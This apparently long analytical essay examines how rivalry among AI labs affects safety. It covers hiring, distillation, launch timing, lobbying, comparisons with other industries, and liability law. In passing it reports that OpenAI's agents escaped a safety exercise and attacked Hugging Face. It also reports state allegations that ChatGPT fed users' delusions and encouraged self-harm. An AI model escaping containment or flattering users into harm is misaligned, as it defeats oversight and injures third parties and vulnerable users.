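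The public is more likely to lose when the labs hire people who would otherwise have checked their work. Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have hired more than 80 professors away from American universities in the past few years, according to a count by The Atlantic cited by the Chinese technology site IT168. Those professors can no longer assess the labs as outsiders, and they train fewer students who could. The labs' high pay also makes it harder for regulators and independent evaluators to recruit.

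It may also weaken the race to the top, which depends on recruits who care about safety. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) reports that Amodei has warned inside Anthropic that more and more people are joining for the money instead of the mission. If so, a careful lab will need to match its rivals' pay as well as have better safety practices.

The law mostly protects hiring a rival's staff. Employees may generally change jobs, and California, where most of the leading labs are based, does not enforce contracts that stop them from working for a competitor. An agreement between labs not to hire each other's staff would probably be illegal. The main limit is trade secret law, which lets researchers take their skills but not confidential code or documents. 智能涌现 reports that some candidates reveal their team's methods as early as the interview, which could violate it.

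### Taking the staff and leaving the company

A licence-and-hire deal lets a large company hire a start-up's best people without a merger. In August 2024 Google licensed technology from Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, and hired its two founders and some of its researchers. Press reports put the price at $2.7 billion. Character.AI said it would rely more on other companies' models and concentrate on its product. Google has since said that it owns no stake in Character.AI, which remains a separate company.

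Competition authorities can review a large merger before it closes, but it is less clear when a licence combined with job offers counts as a merger. IT168 reports that the Federal Trade Commission suggested in 2025 that such deals might be unfair competition, and that the Justice Department then began investigating Google's arrangement with Character.AI.

Noam Shazeer, the founder Google most wanted, left for its rival OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years after the deal. Such deals can hurt ordinary employees more than rivals. According to the Huxiu essay, employees' stock options may end up worthless because nobody has bought the company. Customers may also find that the people who built their product have left.

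These deals don't obviously shorten safety work, but they could hurt outsiders less directly. If the start-up's product later injures someone, the engineers who understand it may be working for a richer company that isn't liable for the injury. A company that bought the whole start-up would usually have taken on its liabilities along with its staff.

### Cutting off a rival's access

In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. According to WIRED, Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, in breach of Anthropic's terms. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models is standard in the industry and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's.

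Anthropic said that it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. That exception matters a great deal for the public, because a complete ban would make it impossible to run safety tests like the ones the two companies published on each other's models the same month. With the exception, nearly all the harm falls on OpenAI, which can afford other coding tools.

Smaller companies and their customers can suffer more. Two months earlier, Anthropic had given the coding start-up Windsurf less than a week's notice before removing most of its direct access to Claude. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for the company to sell Claude to OpenAI. Some of Windsurf's users, who had no part in the dispute, lost the model they preferred or had to pay for it in another way.

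US law generally lets a company choose its customers. The exceptions for monopolists are narrow and would be hard to apply to a lab whose rivals sell similar models. A lab can also use contract terms to limit in advance what customers do with its models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that OpenAI restricts the use of its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and that Anthropic forbids customers to train competing systems without permission. A broad reading of "competing" could cause trouble for many customers, because a general AI model competes with a wide range of software.

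### Buying up memory and selling at a loss

In October 2025 OpenAI announced preliminary agreements with the chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix to supply memory for Stargate, its program of giant data centers. The two companies planned to work toward producing 900,000 wafers of memory chips a month, which press estimates put at about 40% of world output. That figure was a target, not a completed purchase. Many other companies were also buying memory for AI, and prices rose steeply. In December another memory maker, Micron, announced that it would stop selling memory under its consumer brand, Crucial, to better supply larger customers.

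Laptop buyers are outsiders to the AI race, but this tactic makes them pay more. The extra money gives memory makers a reason to build factories, which should eventually bring prices down. There is no similar correction when a criminal breaks into a hospital's software. The tactic therefore costs outsiders money, but it isn't the sort of harm that safety rules exist to prevent.

Smaller labs suffer more lasting harm. Jordan Mills notes in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) that the price and scarcity of advanced chips already exclude most start-ups, regardless of safety rules. Academic safety researchers presumably face the same shortage. Buying this far ahead also gives the buyer a reason to hurry, because it has to earn back the money it has committed.

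Customers like below-cost pricing more than any other tactic. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was losing money on its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro subscription because people used it much more than the company had expected. That was apparently a pricing mistake rather than a plan to drive out rivals. Labs also lose money deliberately while they build a customer base, and investors cover the losses. Meta has recently sold a coding agent at what the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) calls an extremely low price, though outsiders can't tell whether the price covers Meta's costs.

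A rival has to match a low price whether it comes from efficiency or from investors' money. To do so, it might cut safety work that no customer pays for, which would shift some of the burden to the public. This is plausible, but there is no documented case of it. Low prices also give criminals, like everyone else, easier access to AI models.

American courts are reluctant to punish low prices. A rival generally has to show that the seller charged less than its costs and could expect to recover the losses later by charging more. Courts apply a similar test to a buyer accused of bidding up the price of supplies to starve its competitors. An AI lab would have difficulty recovering its losses, because prices in this market fall quickly and several other labs are ready to undercut any lab that raises its prices.

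### Distillation

Distillation is harder to judge because it is a normal research technique, but some companies appear to use fraud to do it. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to improve a model made by Alibaba. Reuters, in a report republished by AsiaOne, found this case by reviewing more than 300 Chinese documents. American companies distill models too. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) records Elon Musk's court testimony that xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models and that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies".

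The complaint against the Chinese companies concerns scale and deception. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had violated its terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI accused those three companies and Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models. Their joint advisory (2026) describes a gray market of "transfer stations" that disguise where requests come from. The agencies accept that distillation itself is legitimate.

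When American officials raised distillation in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials also defended it as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much it helps. The agencies call it the core of these companies' strategy, and an American official told Reuters that it is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and credited engineering, algorithms and data. Sokhansanj notes that DeepSeek, which makes some of China's best models, accounted for only about 150,000 of the exchanges that Anthropic counted, or less than 1%. The agencies also list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic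 released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. This discrepancy doesn't disprove the main charge, but it's a reason not to rely on the details.

Sokhansanj explains why American law doesn't treat distillation as theft. Copyright generally requires a human author, so it rarely protects a model's answers. Trade secret law protects information that its owner keeps secret, and a lab gives these answers to anyone with an account. Breaking a lab's terms may be a breach of contract, but after the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), an ordinary breach usually isn't a computer crime. Someone who uses false identities to regain access after a lab blocks them faces more legal risk under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking.

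Labs whose models are copied lose some of the advantage they paid for, while customers get cheaper models, many of them free to download. The danger to everyone else depends on what the copying transfers. The White House warned in April that copying could weaken safety features, according to New Kerala's *US Flags Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* (2026). A model trained on another's answers might learn to write an attack program without learning to refuse the request. Sokhansanj thinks the government should find out whether this happens before it creates new rights over what models produce. That seems right, since such rights would also let today's leaders stop American start-ups from training on their models' answers.

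Defenses against distillation can also harm people other than rivals. When OpenAI released o1 in 2024, it hid the model's full reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage among other reasons. Hiding the reasoning makes it harder to copy, but also harder for outside researchers to check for signs of deception. The three agencies now advise labs to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation. A wrongly suspected customer could then get worse answers without knowing it.

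### Launch dates and the Navier–Stokes dispute

OpenAI unveiled GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. If OpenAI chose the date to draw attention away from Google, that choice alone would harm only Google. But the Washington Post reported that OpenAI squeezed the main safety tests into one week to meet that date, and invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, though it admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams. The parents of a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT allege in a lawsuit that OpenAI brought the launch forward to beat Google. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death.

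Labs can legally choose when to launch. Their choice does no harm if they set the date after testing, but it creates risk when they have to fit the tests to the date.

Labs also race to announce research results. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, which carries a $1 million prize. Quanta Magazine reported that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had announced solutions to several closely related problems 12 hours earlier. They had worked with the help of AI models, including OpenAI's, in what Buckmaster calls a purely personal collaboration.

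Buckmaster has publicly questioned whether OpenAI rushed down this line of research after learning of their unpublished work, though he says he doesn't know what its model did and isn't accusing anyone. Madison Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that he also asked whether their private sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, could have played a part. He alleges that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI wanted to remove Alpöge as an author because Alpöge works for a competitor. Buckmaster says that when he threatened to go public, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?"

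OpenAI agrees that a rumor set off its effort. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company says it heard on September 1 that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, and decided to try its new model on all those still open. It denies that its researchers or AI agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, but says it can't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

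The dispute is partly about the choice of method. Buckmaster was suspicious because few people were trying to produce a breakdown by applying a smooth outside force to the fluid. OpenAI says it assigned every official version of the problem, with and without such a force, to separate groups of agents. Both teams also relied heavily on published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, so their similar approaches don't prove that one copied the other. Outsiders could settle more of this if they could see OpenAI's prompts and training data.

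The two mathematicians lost some of the credit they might have had. They also felt pressure to publish quickly, so they released papers that Buckmaster considered badly written. Buckmaster was a paying OpenAI customer, and other scientists may now hesitate to put unpublished ideas into a lab's tools. OpenAI lets people with personal accounts opt out of having their data used for training, and by default it doesn't train on business customers' data, but no law gives a mathematician ownership of an approach to a problem. *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* (Voss, 2026) reports that 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, criticized AI labs in an open letter for putting competitive speed before checking and proper credit. The criticism about checking applies less to the proof, which OpenAI verified by computer before publishing.

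The episode also has some bearing on safety. OpenAI began training the model on August 28. Four days later, after hearing a rumor about a competitor, it launched an effort that grew to about 10,000 agents working on this problem at once. This was less than two months after its agents had escaped from a safety exercise and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says it kept its usual strict safeguards, including monitoring and isolation, and there's no evidence that anything went wrong. But it spent millions of dollars, by its own estimate, partly because it was "curious if ours could do it too", as Altman put it. A lab that reacts this quickly to a rumor about mathematics might react at least as quickly to one about self-improving AI.

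### Spending on elections and lobbying

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The largest network of AI super PACs, Leading the Future, gets much of its money from OpenAI executive Greg Brockman and from investors in the company. Brockman later co-wrote OpenAI's proposal for limits on AI. The network says it wants one national policy instead of a patchwork of state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the aim more bluntly as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

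Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who wrote an AI regulation bill and ran for Congress. Sledge (2026) tracked the money for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. According to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Leading the Future and its main opponent, Public First, spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Bores. Bores lost in June. He told The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

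Public First favors stronger safety rules, and Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's parent organization in February 2026, so labs and their backers were funding both sides of the debate over those rules.

After the primaries, Leading the Future became more cautious. By October 26 it had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million. Only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to closely contested general election races. The Intercept also found that the network had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog alleges breaks disclosure rules. If the allegation is correct, part of this campaign was unlawful.

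Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost in November, as did the groups' biggest general election bet, in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts the combined spending of the AI and cryptocurrency groups at $250 million, of which crypto accounted for $170 million, leaving about $80 million for AI. In races where the money could have made a difference, most of the combined total backed losing candidates. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) is more cautious about the cause, concluding that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

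Such money can buy more than election wins. White argues that the crypto groups had power in Congress largely because lawmakers feared them, and that their losses have reduced that fear. The same may be true of AI. A legislator considering a safety bill could already look at what happened to Bores, and since November can also look at South Carolina.

Campaigns against AI bills target safety rules more directly than any other tactic here. How much they harm the public depends on how good the rules are, since defeating a badly written bill may benefit people. But the industry's preference for a national law over state laws is less reassuring because Congress hasn't passed one. Until it does, blocking a state's rules may leave people in that state without comparable protection.

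Lobbying for safety rules can also benefit a lab and hurt its smaller rivals. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, has argued that the leading labs' calls for safety look like a disguised scheme to let "market-dominant" labs write the standards for everyone, as Jordan Mills reports. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are reportedly planning their own standards body, and smaller labs have good reason to want a seat on it. But a rule that hurts Cohere may still protect the public, so Gomez's complaint needs the same scrutiny as the leading labs' proposals.

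Since 2010, US courts have allowed companies and individuals to spend as much as they like on elections if they act independently of candidates. Antitrust law also generally leaves companies free to lobby for rules that hurt their competitors. Voters and disclosure laws are therefore the main checks on this spending and lobbying.

### Where the costs fall

| Tactic | Harm to rivals | Harm to customers | Harm to outsiders | Who benefits |
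|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large hiring offers | Lost staff, higher pay bills | Little | Fewer independent experts | Researchers; customers, as know-how spreads |
| Licence-and-hire deals | Less chance to hire or buy the start-up | A product without its makers | Possibly harder to get compensation | Founders, the hiring company |
| Cutting off access | Loss of a useful tool | Sudden loss of a model they chose | Little, if safety testing can continue | The lab that cuts off access |
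| Buying memory or chips ahead | Shortages, especially for small labs | Fewer suppliers in the long run | Dearer electronics, pressure to hurry | Chip makers, the buyer's own customers |
| Selling below cost | Lost sales | Higher prices later, if rivals leave | Possibly less safety work | Customers, for as long as it lasts |
| Launching to beat a rival | Lost attention | A poorly tested product | Serious, if the date shortens safety tests | Customers, who get the product sooner |
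| Chasing a rival's rumored result | Lost credit | Less trust in the lab's tools | Small so far | The public, if the result is useful |
| Distillation | A smaller lead | Worse answers for honest users under suspicion | Unknown; serious if dangerous abilities spread without safeguards | Users of cheap and open models |
| Campaigns against safety rules | Little | Weaker protection | Serious, if they block good rules | Labs that would have had to comply |
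| Lobbying for safety rules | Higher costs, especially for small labs | Possibly less choice | Little, if the rules are sound | The public, if the rules work |

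## Whether competition lowered safety or quality in other industries

Economists have found that competition had mixed effects on safety and quality in other industries. Biologists racing to publish did worse work, and garages with more local rivals passed more polluting cars at inspection. But American nuclear plants seem to have become safer after utilities sold them into competitive markets, and flying kept getting safer after airlines became free to compete. The effect depends largely on whether customers wanted quality and could judge it, how much a failure hurt the firm itself, and whether a regulator enforced a minimum standard.

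### Racing to publish protein structures

A protein's shape helps explain what it does and how a drug might act on it. To work out the shape, biologists grow crystals of the protein, expose them to X-rays and fit a model to the results. They deposit the structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores it on objective measures such as how closely the model fits the data. The archive also records when the team collected its data and when it deposited the structure, so outsiders can measure both speed and quality, which is possible in few other fields.

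Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied 20,434 protein structures, each the first for its protein. Using only what scientists knew beforehand, they predicted how often other papers would cite each structure, then compared promising proteins (the 90th percentile of predicted citations) with unpromising ones (the 10th). Promising proteins were about 60% more likely to have two teams racing for them. Teams also finished these projects more than two months sooner, on projects that otherwise took about 22 months, and the resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, roughly enough to move an average structure into the bottom quarter.

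Hill and Stein checked whether important proteins had lower-quality structures because they are harder to work on. When they controlled for the size of each protein, which is a good guide to difficulty, the estimate shrank by only 10%. They also looked at publicly funded groups that have less reason to race, because their job is to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and they publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures. These groups took slightly longer over promising proteins, and the quality of their structures fell less steeply as proteins became more promising. The gap between them and ordinary laboratories implies that competition lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations, which Hill and Stein regard as a conservative estimate.

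Later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality, but they usually had to run a new experiment, at about $120,000 for a typical structure. Hill and Stein estimate that this work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion in total since 1971, and it would have been cheaper for the first teams to slow down.

Teams rushed their structures even though other scientists wanted good ones and could check their quality in the archive's scores. They rushed because the credit went to whoever finished first, and a poor structure did its makers little harm. The reward for finishing first didn't have to be large to have this effect. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams that lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish, though winners did get more attention.

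### Garages that pass dirty cars

In New York State, private garages test cars' emissions at a price set by the state. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million of these tests, done at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. After controlling for each car's model, age and mileage, and for the neighborhood, it found that each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised the chance of a pass by about 0.09 percentage points. Since 93% of cars pass, that increase amounts to slightly more than one in every hundred of the cars that would otherwise have failed.

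The evidence of cheating is indirect, but honest testing doesn't explain the details well. Nearby rivals didn't raise pass rates at facilities that test only their own organization's vehicles, such as police cars. They also made little difference to pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to change garages. Competition raised pass rates mainly for cars built in 2000 or earlier, on which cheating was easier. A mechanic can erase a car's fault codes just before the test, but this also resets the car's self-checks, and the rules allowed older cars to have more of these checks unfinished.

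The garages had good reason to be lenient, because a driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to come back the next year, and a regular customer's repairs can be worth thousands of dollars a year. New garages, which had few loyal customers, responded to rivals several times as strongly as established ones did. The state fixed the price, so garages couldn't attract drivers with a discount. Competition might do less damage in a market where firms can compete on price.

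The drivers got what they wanted, but the exhaust harmed the people who breathed it. The state regulator audited every facility at least once in 2010, revoked 66 licenses and suspended 109. But it couldn't attend every test, so a garage could expect to get away with a lot of misconduct.

Passing a car that should fail is illegal, so this is evidence about misconduct, not lawful tactics. Still, a garage that will break the law to keep a customer would presumably also bend a standard that no law protects. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research, based on cars' real emissions, that also found more cheating by car makers where competition was fiercer. But European car makers have also agreed among themselves not to compete on emissions technology, so less competition does not guarantee clean cars.

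### Nuclear plants that had to earn their keep

Before the late 1990s, local monopolies owned most American nuclear plants, and state officials set electricity prices to cover the monopolies' costs. Many states then opened electricity generation to competition, and utilities transferred about half of the country's reactors to companies that had to sell power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

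Hausman (2013), in *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*, compared the change in safety at these reactors with the change at those that stayed under price regulation, 103 in all. Because both groups faced the same national trends, a difference between them is more likely to come from the sales. The results favored the new owners:

| Measure | Change after the sale | Change for a given amount of electricity |
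|---|---|---|
| Unplanned shutdowns and power changes | −17% | −28% |
| Fires | −46% | −54% |
| Serious enforcement actions by the regulator | −35% | −42% |

The estimates in the middle column are imprecise, and those for shutdowns and enforcement actions are also compatible with an increase of about 6%. The figures in the last column are firmer, though the one for fires is only marginally significant. The plants were also producing considerably more electricity than before, which created more opportunities for accidents. The published version of Hausman's study, *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), also concluded that safety improved.

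Hausman attributes this to idle reactors becoming very expensive for their owners. Customers can't have caused it, because the electricity is the same however carefully a plant is run. Nuclear plants cost a lot to build but little to run, at 2.17 cents per kilowatt-hour compared with 4.05 for plants that burn fossil fuels. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells power at 4.05 cents, its owner loses about $450,000 in operating profit each day it stands idle. Under the old system, a utility could often pass the cost of replacement power on to its customers. The new owners had to bear the loss themselves, so they had more reason to prevent the faults that shut a plant down.

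That reason applies only to safety work that also keeps the plant running. Hausman notes that it might not help with guarding the site or storing used fuel, neither of which affects how much power a plant sells. The study also could not measure the risk of a meltdown, so it had to assume that plants with fewer small failures are also less likely to melt down.

The result also depended on a regulator that could close an unsafe plant. In a later summary, Hausman (2014) warned that the improvement might not have happened under weaker rules, and that the owner of a plant about to close for good might skip repairs. The sales changed the plants' managers as well as their incentives, so competition may not explain all of the improvement.

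### Airlines after 1978

In 1978 the US government stopped controlling airlines' fares and routes, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) kept its safety rules. Many people expected airlines to spend less on maintenance. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose 1991), a review of the research, found little sign that they had done so at the expense of safety. Large airlines' accident rate was 54% lower in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before. Accidents caused by equipment failure, which neglected maintenance should make more common, fell even faster.

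This evidence is weaker than Hausman's, because no comparable group of airlines stayed under the old system. Flying had been getting safer since at least the 1950s, and after 1978 it kept getting safer at about the rate expected from the earlier trend. Deregulation therefore doesn't seem to have made flying more dangerous, but the figures don't show that it made flying safer either. It may have saved lives on the roads, since lower fares led some people to fly instead of drive. Rose doubted the largest estimate of this effect, but calculated that even a fifth of it would mean more than 300 lives saved a year.

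The safety record of new airlines is harder to interpret. From 1979 to 1986, a passenger's risk of dying on a flight was about 1 in 870,000 on new jet airlines and 1 in 11.8 million on established ones. But only three of the 19 new airlines had a fatal accident, and each had one. When researchers counted all accidents instead of only deaths, new airlines generally did no worse than established ones.

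Competition could still harm safety indirectly, by reducing profits. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. When an airline's operating margin rose by 7.6 percentage points, its accident rate the next year was about 7% lower. The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own average, which suggests it wasn't simply due to good managers being good at both profits and safety. It was clearest among the smaller airlines in the sample and absent among the largest, which may have had easier access to money or more attention from inspectors.

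Rose said that this doesn't argue for or against deregulation. To draw a conclusion about deregulation, a researcher would also have to know how much it reduced profits. Madsen's later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 also complicates the link between profits and safety. According to a summary by BYU (Brigham Young University), airlines were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. If that's right, the airline to worry about is one that is close to its target and might be tempted to cut something to be sure of meeting it.

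Passengers can't inspect an engine, but they do react to crashes, though not for long. After a DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, about a third of the passengers who would normally have booked a DC-10 avoided it for the first two weeks. Within eight weeks, bookings had nearly recovered. Investors also reacted to fatal crashes, and an airline's market value fell by about 1.3% on the first trading day afterward, a real but modest loss.

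The FAA's rules probably did more to improve airline safety than pressure from passengers did. At about the time of deregulation, the agency tightened its requirements for small commuter airlines, including those for pilot training and maintenance, and the rate of passenger deaths on commuter airlines fell by more than half. But the accident rate at large airlines fell by a similar amount over the same years, so the tighter rules may not account for the decline.

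### How far frontier AI resembles these cases

| | Could customers judge quality? | Did they want it? | What did a failure cost the firm? | Did a regulator enforce a minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Yes, from published scores | Yes | Little | No |
| Emissions tests | They saw only the result | No, they wanted a pass | Its license, if caught | Yes, but cheating was hard to detect |
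| Nuclear plants | No | They couldn't choose | Large losses for every idle day | Yes, with power to close a plant |
| Airlines | Mostly only after a crash | Yes | Some passengers and market value | Yes |
| Frontier AI | In part | Yes, for faults that affect them | Depends on who is harmed | No routine safety license in the US |

An AI lab deciding how long to test a new model is in much the same position as the biologists. It gains by being first, can't see its rivals' progress, and can finish sooner by working less carefully. Hill and Stein's results therefore make it more believable that competition shortened the testing of OpenAI's o3, as some testers said. The results also suggest that publishing test results won't stop labs from rushing if customers and investors mainly reward whichever lab releases first. They don't show how large the effect is among AI labs, because a biology lab seeking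 citations and a company with billions of dollars at stake may respond very differently.

The two cases differ most in the consequences of flawed work. An imprecise protein structure mostly wastes money until someone improves it. A lab can correct a model after release, and often does, but the correction comes too late for a hospital that has already lost its patients' files. If the lab has let people download the model, it can't take the faulty version back.

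Frontier AI is more like nuclear power when a safety failure interrupts the lab's own business. A lab loses sales if its model leaks customers' data, and OpenAI lost time in September 2026 when it delayed training after a safety failure, much as a reactor's owner does after a fault. But OpenAI chose to delay, whereas an official can order a reactor to shut down. Labs also have to replace their best models every few months, while a reactor's owner earns money by running the same machine steadily for decades.

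When a criminal uses a model against a stranger, the lab's position is closer to the garage's, because the customer is satisfied and somebody else suffers. The resemblance is only partial, since almost every driver wants a pass but very few of a lab's customers want help with a crime, so the lab loses little business by refusing. The pressure to be permissive is stronger for borderline requests, where a cautious model annoys many honest customers who can easily find a more permissive rival.

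Rose's work on profits is the hardest to apply to AI labs, because labs that lose money can operate for years on investors' money. A low margin therefore doesn't necessarily leave them short of money for safety. Her results still suggest that an inspector with limited time should look closely at smaller labs under financial strain as well as at the leaders.

The garages are an even better comparison for the labs' outside evaluators. Both check for dangers to the public while working for a client who wants to pass. If labs can choose among the licensed private testers or regulators that Amodei and Hadfield have discussed, the testers will have a reason to be lenient, and New York's experience suggests that licenses and occasional audits won't entirely prevent leniency. An evaluator with a reputation for rigor may resist this pressure better than a garage that hopes to sell repairs. But there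 are only a few leading labs, so losing one as a client would hurt an evaluator far more than losing one driver hurts a garage. A government could remove much of the pressure by assigning testers to labs and paying the testers from a fee that every lab owes, whatever the result.

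## Whether liability and safety law make labs answer for the risks they create

In the invented example of two labs, rushing earned a lab 3 and did 10 of harm to outsiders, so any charge above 3 was enough to make both labs test. Liability, the legal duty to pay damages for harm, could impose that charge without an official deciding how long a test should last. Mark Zuckerberg was relying on this effect when he said labs already face "significant liability". But a lab responds only to the damages it expects to pay, and when the victims are outsiders, those are probably a small part of the 10.

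### Why damages often fall short

Courts apply two main standards. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than a reasonable firm would have, so a judge or jury has to decide how much testing is reasonable. If every lab tests for four weeks, that may look normal, but a court can still find a whole industry careless. In 1932 an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, although few tugs carried them. A court would find it harder to decide which tests a frontier model needs than to decide that a tugboat needs a radio.

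Victims also have to trace the harm to a lab. A hospital may never learn that the criminal who stole its files used AI, let alone which lab's. If it does find out, the lab can reply that the criminal is to blame and could have used another model. If half of the victims can identify the lab, and half of those win full damages, the lab pays for a quarter of the harm. In the example, that is 2.5, less than the 3 the lab gained by rushing.

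Outsiders have fewer legal claims than customers do. A customer can base a claim on a contract or a false advertisement. The hospital has neither, so it must usually show that the lab owed it a duty of care. Even then, negligence law mainly compensates for injury and property damage, so a business that only loses a week's sales may get nothing.

The economist Steven Shavell analyzed a further difficulty in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A firm is judgment-proof if it can't pay for the full harm it causes, so the threat of damages deters it too little. Suppose a lab that tests has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion, and rushing raises the chance to 2%. Rushing then adds $10 billion of expected harm and earns the lab an extra $3 billion. If the lab could pay in full, it would test. But suppose its victims can collect only $200 billion before it goes bankrupt:

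| | Expected damages if it tests | Expected damages if it rushes | Extra cost of rushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $2 billion | $4 billion | $2 billion |
| Negligence | 0 | $4 billion | $4 billion |

Under strict liability, the lab rushes because rushing gains it $3 billion and costs it $2 billion. Negligence works better here because a lab that tests carefully avoids all liability. That advantage depends on the court knowing what careful testing looks like, and it disappears if victims can collect less than $150 billion.

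Investors value Anthropic and OpenAI at roughly $1.2 trillion each, but most of that value is expected future profit, which a disaster would largely destroy just when the victims needed it. The $200 billion figure may therefore not be as low as it seems. Insurance would help only up to a point, as Anthropic warned its investors.

Lawsuits are also slow compared with AI development. The parents who blame the hurried launch of GPT-4o for their child's death sued 15 months after that launch, and by then OpenAI had released GPT-5. A possible judgment years away can still deter a lab, but a lab that fears losing its lead this quarter may not give it much weight.

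In an earlier paper, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell asked when the state should set safety rules in advance instead of relying on damages. Rules do better when firms can't pay for the harm or are likely to escape a lawsuit, while damages do better when firms understand the risks of their work much better than officials do. Frontier labs meet all three conditions, which is a good reason to use both.

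### The suits against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. The states share the same lawyers, and large parts of their complaints are identical (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states say that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, and that it then fed users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some of them to hurt themselves or others.

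Rivalry is part of the states' case against OpenAI. Their core claim, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*, is that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while speeding up its safety testing. Florida, which on June 1 became the first state to sue OpenAI, alleges that the company put profit above users' safety to win the AI "arms race", according to Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* (2026). Florida is also suing Sam Altman personally. A chief executive who might have to pay personally has a reason to be cautious even if bankruptcy would limit what the company pays.

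The eight states rely on consumer protection law, which avoids several of the difficulties above. A state can sue on behalf of all its residents and win by showing that OpenAI misled them, without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* gives Florida's maximum penalty as $10,000 per violation, so if a court counted 100,000 misled users as separate violations, the total could reach $1 billion.

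But these laws mainly protect customers. A hospital that never used ChatGPT wasn't deceived by OpenAI's advertising. A lab can also avoid a charge of deception by promising less, which wouldn't make its models any safer.

Besides money, the states are seeking court orders that would make OpenAI change how ChatGPT works, and some of their demands would restrict self-improving models until OpenAI can demonstrate that those models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Such an order could prevent harm, as a safety rule does, but it would bind only OpenAI, so its rivals could carry on.

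OpenAI answers that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it will keep adding safeguards. It also says it wants to work with states on policies for the entire industry, "not just one company". That position serves its interests as a defendant, but it is a fair point about competition and close to the argument for a common rule. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports that after agreeing to an $18 billion settlement and new child-safety measures, Meta quickly urged its competitors in August to adopt similar measures.

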